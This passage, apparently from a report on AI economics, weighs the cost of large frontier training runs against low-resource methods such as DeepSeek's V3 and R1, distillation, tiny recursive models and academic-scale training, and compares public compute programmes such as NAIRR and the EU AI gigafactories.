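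The developer should then spend equal sums on a somewhat larger training run and on ways to improve the current model, such as more reinforcement learning, better data or longer reasoning, and compare the results. The comparison should include the cost of serving customers, because a larger model costs more for every answer, while longer reasoning costs more only when someone uses it. If $100 million of better data raises the success rate more than $100 million of extra training, the developer can postpone the tenfold run.

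A developer with a larger budget can get a result sooner instead of waiting for costs to fall. If cheaper chips and better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed result 3.9-fold a year, a developer who spends ten times as much gets the result about 20 months early. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured for small models, the head start is a little over three years. For a $4.6 billion run, it costs about $4.1 billion more than waiting. A company could earn this back if customers pay enough for the better model before competitors match it, while a public laboratory that wants the model for research would have to show that it needs the results that soon.

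## Testing whether low-resource methods can replace scale

If a method matched the best large models at a small fraction of their price, developers would not have to choose between paying now and waiting. Companies and researchers often announce results like this, such as a reasoning model trained for $294,000 or a network ten thousand times smaller than its rivals. Many of these results are real, but the advertised price seldom covers the same work as the large-model price it is compared with.

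### Five questions about a cheap method

1. Which costs does the price include? Comparing the last stage of one project with the whole of another exaggerates the saving.
2. Did a larger model supply training data, outputs or starting weights (its trained parameters)? If so, the method could not have worked before somebody paid for the larger model.
3. How broad were the tests? A small model can match a large one in competition mathematics and still know much less about history or law.
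4. Were the rivals current? Beating last year's models may only show that a year has passed.
5. Does the method keep improving with more compute? If it does, developers with large budgets will use it too, and it won't close the gap between them and everyone else.

A low-resource method can replace scale for a particular kind of work if it matches current large models on broad tests of that work, is still cheap when all its costs are counted, and doesn't rely on a larger model. A method that does rely on one can spread the benefits of a large project, but someone still has to carry out that project.

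The question about costs applies to small academic studies as well as to companies. *DeepLoop* (2026), which tests language models that pass each token through the same layers several times, presents experiments that took about 3,700 GPU-hours. Its appendix lists another 7,000 for exploratory runs left out of the main paper. The whole project therefore used almost three times as much compute as the published results. Most papers do not report the compute used for exploratory runs.

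### DeepSeek's $5.6 million model

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored about as well on tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then two leading closed models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its training time as 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.576 million, or 1.2 times the reference price of GPT-3.

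The number is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about ten times GPT-3's compute. To do this in the reported time, each chip had to run at about a third of its 16-bit peak speed, which is normal for a well-run project.

V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design to keep the number of operations down. Many layers contain a large set of small networks, the experts, and a router that scores each expert for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. If the router always sent tokens to the same experts, the rest would learn little and their chips would sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the correction for experts that received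 too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

This design accounts for almost all of V3's saving in GPU-hours over Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with similar or slightly lower scores. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama's training time at 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times V3's. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses.

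DeepSeek-V3's training compute was in line with earlier trends. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied existing scaling formulas to its size and design and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.4 times as much as V3, and scores V3 somewhat higher on its capability index. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would have cut it about sevenfold in the 21 months between the two releases.

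The $5.576 million covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute spending at three other companies. If V3's final run made up a similar share, DeepSeek's total research compute spending would be $25 million to $58 million. Buying the 2,048 chips at the H100's 2023 price would have cost another $61 million or so. Published estimates for the whole project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

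V3 shows how much a careful team can get from a few million dollars of compute, but developers with a thousand times as much can use the same methods, including mixtures of experts. Google's GLaM already used only a small part of its parameters for each token in 2021, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates about 5 billion of its 120 billion, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

### DeepSeek's $294,000 reasoning model

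R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, reasons at length before it answers. Its training began with V3's weights and used reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, for example a mathematics problem with a known solution.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, mainly for being correct.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
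4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. An early version, R1-Zero, began at 15.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and reached 77.9% without worked examples from people.

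Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, training R1 took another 80 hours, and preparing data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The reinforcement learning was about 5% of the combined cost, excluding experiments.

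CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* cites a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Compared with that, the $294,000 figure suggests that R1 was at least 340 times cheaper to train. Including V3's cost lowers the factor to about 17, and V3 also benefited from newer chips and methods.

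The roughly $530,000 that MiniMax reported for its M1 model also covers only the reinforcement learning, which followed further training on 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 uses 46 billion parameters per token, so at V3's computing speed and GPU rental rate, that earlier stage alone would have cost about $3.5 million.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples those models had generated, but acknowledged that V3's web data would contain some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not used such examples, though other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested that the method did not need them.

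### Learning from a larger model's answers

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In one form, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a text reads "she poured the tea into a" and continues with "cup". Ordinary training raises the probability of "cup" and lowers all the others. A teacher might give "cup" 60% and "mug" 25%, so the student also learns that "mug" was a reasonable guess. Training minimizes

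loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Companies that sell access to a model often hide these probabilities, so many projects use a simpler method in which the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict their text. DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's answers this way and reports that they reasoned better afterward. V3 also gained some of its reasoning ability from an R1-series model. V3's stated cost includes only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, for everything after the main training, which is far too little to include the cost of the teacher.

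An extreme case is *s1* (2025), which trained a model to reason with just 1,000 examples. It started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open model with 32 billion parameters, and used worked solutions generated by Google's Gemini 2.0. The resulting model, s1-32B, nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Thinking on AIME 2024. It also used budget forcing, in which a program blocks the marker that ends the reasoning if the model is about to stop too early. The model then continues and may find its mistake. The gains flattened out after about six blocks, and more could send the model into repetitive loops.

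Training on 1,000 examples would cost less than $40 at October 2026 H100 rents, even if each example were 10,000 tokens long and the model trained on all of them ten times, using 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The starting model cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that the 14-billion-parameter version took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the larger version was trained on as much text, it took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost around $7 million at the same rents, in addition to the cost of developing Gemini.

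*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that the starting model's weights already contained the ability to reason. On this view, the 1,000 examples mostly taught the model when to use an ability it had acquired during its long and expensive training. The teacher matters as well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's solutions with those of a newer teacher, R1.

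DeepScaleR, which builds on a DeepSeek model, shows that reinforcement learning can also be cheap once someone else has paid for the base model. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), its developers reported using 3,800 GPU-hours at a cost of about $4,500. A university group can easily afford such work and learn a lot from it. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, and a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model writes, translates or answers questions about the world. Neither project makes large training runs unnecessary, because both depend on models that such runs produced.

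### Starting from scratch with little text

The BabyLM Challenge removes most of this dependence by asking researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 2,000 times as many words as a child hears.

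The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, and each model may go through them at most ten times. Many of the tests concern grammar. BLiMP, for example, presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues drew recommendations from more than 30 entries in the first round.

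In the 2025 round, the best system for language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Its designers changed which words were hidden during training. Other strong entries combined masked-word prediction with next-word prediction, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). These methods let a model learn more from each sentence because it can train on the same sentence many times with different words hidden.

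BabyLM ranks its entries against one another, so winning does not show that a small model can do what GPT-3 does. The rules also limit the number of training words but not FLOP, so a team with more compute can train a bigger model on the same text. The challenge therefore tests learning from little data, which can still take a lot of compute. Another track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes, so it still relies on scale.

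Success at BabyLM could help large projects more than small ones. Making the best use of a $13.8 billion training run would take more text than developers may be able to find. A method that let a model learn as much from a tenth of the text would remove that obstacle. Nobody knows whether methods that work on 10 million words still help a model trained on trillions.

Hobbyists and researchers also compete to train a model of GPT-2's quality from scratch in the shortest time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has published nanochat, a compact program that trains a small chatbot on a single rented machine. Reproducing GPT-2 cheaply is useful for teaching and for testing new training methods, but GPT-2 was already out of date in 2020. Frontier developers can also easily copy an improvement that shortens such a run, if it still works on larger models.

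### A tiny network that solves puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is the best candidate for a method that replaces scale. It has 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many, and it solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. TRM scored 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports in *Less is More* that these scores were higher than those of DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

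TRM gets its results by using a two-layer network over and over, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes:

1. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes.
2. It updates the notes several times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves.
3. It uses the notes to improve the answer.
4. It repeats the last two steps up to 16 times, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes.

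*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3% on the first version. TRM did better with about a quarter of the parameters. The two designs also differ in other ways, but this comparison gives no reason to think a larger TRM would do better.

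A network with few parameters can still need substantial compute if it runs many times, because each run repeats the work. *DeepLoop* measured this for a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Training took 37 GPU-hours when each token went through the layers once and 200 when it went through seven times, with no increase in parameters. TRM takes very little storage, and probably little compute to train, but the saving in compute is smaller than its parameter count implies.

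The tests were also narrow. R1 and Gemini can attempt ARC puzzles and also write letters or fix programs, while TRM solves only the kind of puzzle it was trained on. It also relies on many altered copies of its training puzzles and on a set of learned numbers for each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines whether TRM's score reflects general reasoning or knowledge of this dataset combined with extra computing at test time. If the learned numbers are essential, TRM would need more training before it could attempt a new puzzle.

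TRM's lead over large models did not last. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released about four months after TRM, scored 98% on the first version of the benchmark at 52 cents per puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. TRM remains good evidence that a suitable design can beat much larger general models on a narrow problem for a time. It may still be preferable for anyone who needs only that problem solved and can accept a score of 45%.

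### Whether efficiency follows scale

Gwern argued that cheap models come after expensive ones because developers derive them from the expensive ones. The cases support this for only some methods.

| Case | Help from a larger model | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reasoning examples from a model of the R1 series, late in training | Savings that large projects also use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Starting weights from V3 | Following scale, with a method that large projects also use |
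| s1 and DeepScaleR | Starting weights, and for s1 also worked solutions | Following scale |
| BabyLM's main tracks | None required | Savings that large projects might use |
| GPT-2 speed records | No starting weights | Savings that large projects might use |
| Tiny Recursive Model | None | Replacing scale on one kind of puzzle, for a few months |

Gwern's claim is too strong as a general rule. TRM, BabyLM's winners, and the mixture of experts did not come from larger models, and the simple statistical methods that Varoquaux and colleagues described work without any large model. But none of these methods produced a general assistant.

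The claim is much better supported for general assistants. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of collecting answers from Claude. Denain and Wu also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because a model can pick up the habit from the large amount of Claude's text on the web. These developers might have built good models without Claude's answers. R1-Zero's jump on AIME suggests that a company with a strong base model can train it to reason without a teacher model, in which case using a teacher mainly saves money and time.

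Distillation is also less efficient than its reputation suggests. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several compressed models with the larger ones that their developers had distilled or pruned (shrunk by removing parts). Only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, performed better for its size than its original. The others were cheaper to run but performed worse for their size, perhaps because their developers had not trained them for long enough.

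### Whether small models catch up through density

Xiao and colleagues measured performance for size with a quantity they call capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is the size of the reference model that would perform equally well, divided by the model's actual size, so a model with a density of 3 does as well as a reference model three times its size. To find the numerator, researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve from size to loss. They then used other, better-trained models to fit a second curve from loss to test scores.

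Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version with 51 models found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, a new model can match a year-old one with less than a tenth of the parameters. MiniCPM-1, for example, roughly equalled Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters.

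The rise in density that the law describes makes good models much cheaper to run, but not necessarily cheaper to train. The reference models' curve assumes 1 trillion training tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more text. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to larger and better collections of text. Meta's first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3 took, although the model has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

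The five tests behind the original figures covered examination questions, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that small models do not catch up in factual knowledge. A better method can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but the model cannot work out a particular museum's opening date from general principles. It has to store the date, and experiments suggest that a parameter holds about 2 to 4 bits of factual information.

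Li tested many models on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity. Among open models of known size, the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. If knowledge had followed the densing law, the share of correct answers would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times the measured rate.

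Li removed questions that a weaker reference model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not. This filter makes scores follow model size more closely, so the 91% is probably too high. The filter is less likely to have hidden a strong improvement over time. A small model with a search engine can look up many facts it hasn't stored, so the limit matters less to some users than to others.

### How closely open models follow the leaders

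From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capability index. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and found the latest date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the older leader's. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

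Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and leading companies do not always release their best models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

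The months by which open models trail the leader may matter less than they did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models of 2026, can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If they are right, an open model can take paying customers from the leader even when it is some months behind.

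Open models can be expensive to train, even though they are free to download. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Other open models use far less compute than the leading models. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, much less certainly, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier and scored slightly higher. K2.5's final training run would cost about $11 million at October 2026 H100 rents, around 2.4 times the reference price of GPT-3. If final runs account for a tenth of Moonshot's research spending, as they did at OpenAI, the whole research programme would cost more than $100 million, a very large sum for a university though a small one for a frontier developer.

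A company considering the $13.8 billion run would have less time to earn the money back if rivals followed closely. If a rival offered an equally good model after six months, the run would have to bring in an extra $2.3 billion a month until then to pay for itself, not counting the cost of serving customers. The lag measured so far may not apply to such a project, because no follower has yet had to match a training run 3,000 times as expensive as GPT-3's.

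## Dividing research effort between large and small projects

Critics of scaling concluded that machine learning should put more effort into low-resource methods, but nobody decides this for the whole field. A university group with four chips can't pay for a $13.8 billion training run, and a company that can has little reason to limit itself to four chips. Public funders do have a choice, because the same money can buy one large machine or support hundreds of small projects.

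### What universities still do

Universities used to train most of the large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. University laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The rest were mostly joint projects.

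Lack of money is only part of the reason universities run few large projects. Running a large cluster also takes specialist engineers, and few universities employ them. Besiroglu and colleagues add that academics look for new insights, while companies will pay a lot for a small improvement in a well-explored area.

Universities still produce most of the research about large models. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and found 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other work builds on. The share of papers about these models grew from 2% to 35% in two years. Senior authors at universities wrote more than three times as many of these papers as senior authors at companies. About 85% of these papers dealt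 with adapting or running a trained model, and 13% with the main training stage.

Most machine learning research needs little hardware. The median paper used four GPUs, although a few huge projects raised the average to 46. Institutions with more computing power tended to have more citations per paper, but the number of GPUs alone made only a modest difference. Rich institutions also have well-known researchers, so the correlation doesn't show that more computing power leads to more citations. At one conference, accepted papers had used somewhat more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the range of GPU counts was almost the same in both groups.

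These figures are rough because only about a sixth of the papers gave the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. Among those whose answers they could compare with the published papers, 46% had used more GPUs than they had reported.

### Choosing a project for a few chips

Many academics assume that they can't train a language model from scratch. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics about their hardware. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days, or sometimes weeks, at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so the respondents may not be typical, but their answers are consistent with the median of four GPUs in published papers.

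Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long it would take to train several known models on such machines. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of open language models.

| Model size (parameters) | Days on four A100s (machine costs $85,000) | Days on eight H100s (machine costs $250,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 |
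| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |

With standard settings, the billion-parameter model would have taken 41 days instead of 18 on the four A100s. To find faster settings, the team tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as splitting the model's parameters among the GPUs. These methods usually slow training, but the memory they free lets each GPU process more text at once.

Real runs would probably take longer than estimated, because the team timed only a few training steps on random data and extrapolated. The measured speeds imply that the chips ran at about 70% of their peak, while Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for most company runs. Even at half the measured speed, a group could train a billion-parameter model in five weeks. If the hardware's price is spread over five years of constant use, the hardware cost of one run at the measured speed is about $800.

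A group can train small models or study large ones that somebody else has trained. Open models let it study systems close to the frontier for very little money, but it can't change how those models learned, and developers often don't publish the training data. Training small models from scratch allows controlled experiments, in which two models differ in only one way. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective. Three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Work on theory or better tests may need hardly any compute.

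A project whose only result would be a record score on a popular benchmark is a poor choice for a small group, because a company can beat the score with its next release. Building a thesis on a closed model is also risky, because the owner may change or withdraw it. Testing a new training method at just one model size is of little use to other researchers, since the gain may vanish in a larger model. A single training run that occupies the group's only machine for half a year leaves no time to repeat it if something goes wrong.

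### What public programmes can buy

Governments and universities own a shrinking share of the largest AI computers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 of these machines and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The increase is clear, but the exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

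The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main American programme for researchers, gives them access to computers, data and models from public bodies and companies. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, it has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs NAIRR, is setting up a permanent operations centre, although the programme still has no permanent basis in law. Through a related programme, NSF is offering $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, which is 0.7% of the cost of the example run. That money is for coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and charities are supposed to supply most of the computing.

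In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful systems and wants broad access to the level below. She says researchers must stay within "shooting distance" of the top, or they will have no way to take a new idea from a first test to a large system. This is a sensible aim for an agency with NSF's budget, but the level below the frontier also gets more expensive every year.

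The European Union plans something much larger: up to seven "gigafactories", data centres that companies will build and run with public support. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four medium-sized sites must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones at least 100,000 each. The European Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment, a third of it public. At the exchange rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the public share is $11.4 billion, or 83% of the cost of the $13.8 billion run.

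Most of the public money is not yet certain. According to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*, the EU would give medium-sized sites up to €100 million each and large sites up to €200 million each in the first phase, for a total of €1 billion. That €1 billion is firm, and member states are expected to match it, but the other €4 billion of EU money depends on the next long-term budget.

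A large site could carry out the example project if the goal is to use a fixed amount of compute. Using 3,000 times GPT-3's compute takes about 660 million H100-hours, or nine months on 100,000 chips as fast as an H100. Newer chips would need less time. But if the goal is to match a company that spends $13.8 billion at October 2026 rents, the same site would need almost six years. Europe's researchers would also have to share the site with companies. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes a scheme in which public bodies buy some of the sites' computing time.

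The programme already shows some of the ways public investment in large machines can go wrong. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, but these were initial, non-binding expressions of interest. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, three participants and several industry experts fear that few European companies want to rent computers to train their own models, and object that the public money covers only chips, not buildings, staff or electricity. These sources are anonymous and the report is second-hand, but the delays are documented. The deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026) moved it to February for the medium-sized sites so that governments could finish their budgets, and El Derecho's *Bruselas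 amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives the latest deadline for the large ones as 30 December.

Many small grants avoid these problems and spread the risk over more ideas, but they can leave every group with too little compute to check whether a result holds for larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that public compute should go to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as examining how large models work, improving safety and security, building models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers, and testing risky new approaches. This would rule out paying for a slightly worse copy of a model anyone can download.

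### Whether more compute always wins

The best-known argument for large projects is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that make use of more compute eventually outperform the alternatives. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but later limited the programs, and simpler methods overtook them as computing got cheaper. In chess, deep search beat programs that used human strategy. In speech recognition and computer vision, learning methods beat programs built on human knowledge.

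The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the idea that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't refute Sutton's main advice, which is to prefer methods that keep improving as compute grows. A group with four GPUs can follow that advice by checking whether its method's advantage grows or shrinks with model size, so the lesson is a poor argument for giving all the money to the largest runs. Sutton has since questioned whether language models are an example of the lesson, because they depend on text that people wrote and do not learn from their own experience.

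The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if another idea is better. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep learning by the 1980s, but the method became widely used only after they began to run it on GPUs, which engineers had designed for video games. If a different kind of chip had become cheap, a different method might have succeeded. If so, the successes in Sutton's essay are biased evidence, because nobody knows how the other ideas would have done on hardware that suited them.

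The bias has probably grown since 2020, because chip designers have given more and more of each chip to the multiplications that today's networks use. Software adds to the bias, because part of the speed that Khandelwal and colleagues gained came from code that specialists had written by hand for existing designs, and new designs lack such code. But a funder can't use this argument to decide which neglected idea to support. Most groups have to use the chips they can buy, so an idea that needs a new kind of chip is a project for a funder or a large company.

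### Whether ideas are the limit again

Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become weak and unpredictable. She points to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and to gains that don't require a larger training run. She also blames the belief in scaling for pushing universities out of the field and for making companies more secretive.

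A small new model that beats a large old one shows that methods have improved, but it doesn't show that size has stopped helping, because developers usually get better results from their larger models than their smaller ones. Hooker's case is stronger as a warning against judging a project by its compute alone. She has a stake in the question because she founded a company that is pursuing alternatives to scaling.

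Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar claim in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a safe way to invest, while nobody can promise that research will find anything. He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

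Sutskever later clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, so rising test scores in 2026 are not evidence against his view. His history is a good argument for small research projects, but it omits how people learned that the Transformer was so useful. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, its inventors could find it with 64 GPUs, but only much larger runs could show how large that advantage would become. Sutskever also has a commercial reason to say that ideas matter more than the size of the computer, because his company has far less money than OpenAI.

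### Small runs as a guide to large ones

Developers connect small and large projects by testing an idea on a series of models, each several times larger than the last, and extrapolating the trend in their loss. For the $13.8 billion run, a series of five models might look like this.

| Share of the large run's compute | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1/3,000 | $4.6 million |
| 1/1,000 | $13.8 million |
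| 1/300 | $46 million |
| 1/100 | $138 million |

The full series of progressively larger test runs costs $204 million, or 1.5% of the large run. Most ideas never need the more expensive tests, and the three cheapest cost about $20 million in total.

Testing methods on models of several sizes can keep researchers from rejecting a good idea. Suppose method A has a loss of 0.50 above the floor on the smallest model, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers this gap by 10%. Method B starts with a gap of 0.55, but each tenfold increase lowers it by 15%. B looks worse on the smallest model but overtakes A after a roughly 50-fold increase in compute. After a 1,000-fold increase, B's gap is 0.34, compared with 0.36 for A.

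Researchers can predict some of a large model's results very accurately from much smaller models. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports that it predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. Other abilities were harder to forecast, and on one test scores fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

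Choosing between methods that are nearly equal is harder. For *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 25 collections of text. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million parameters, they picked the better one for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Fitting trends across several sizes was no more accurate for the same compute. The larger model had only seven times as many parameters, and a jump of a thousandfold or more leaves much more room for error.

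Some results from small models don't hold for large ones. The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, often differs with model size. The value of carefully filtered text and the risk that a run breaks down also change with size. A flaw in small experiments can also mislead everyone who relies on their results, as happened with the advice of Kaplan and colleagues.

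### How a frontier developer can divide its compute

Frontier developers already spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. They can put more into the next large run, into improving their current methods, or into approaches that may replace those methods.

A larger run is attractive when a ladder of smaller runs predicted the last one well and customers will pay for the expected gain. The developer can also distill cheaper models from the strong one it produces. Work on present methods usually pays back sooner, because saving 5% on a $13.8 billion run is worth $690 million. New approaches are the least certain, so a company short of chips will be tempted to drop them first. But they protect it in case a competitor finds the next Transformer, so it makes sense to keep some money for them even if most fail.

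A developer has probably put too much into large runs if its researchers wait weeks for the chips to test an idea, or if the last run gained less than the cheaper improvements made alongside it. The opposite mistake is to collect hundreds of small gains without testing them together, since improvements that overlap may add very little when combined in one model. Another bad sign is when every new approach is a variation on the same network, since they would all fail for the same reasons.

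### Dividing a public budget of $1 billion

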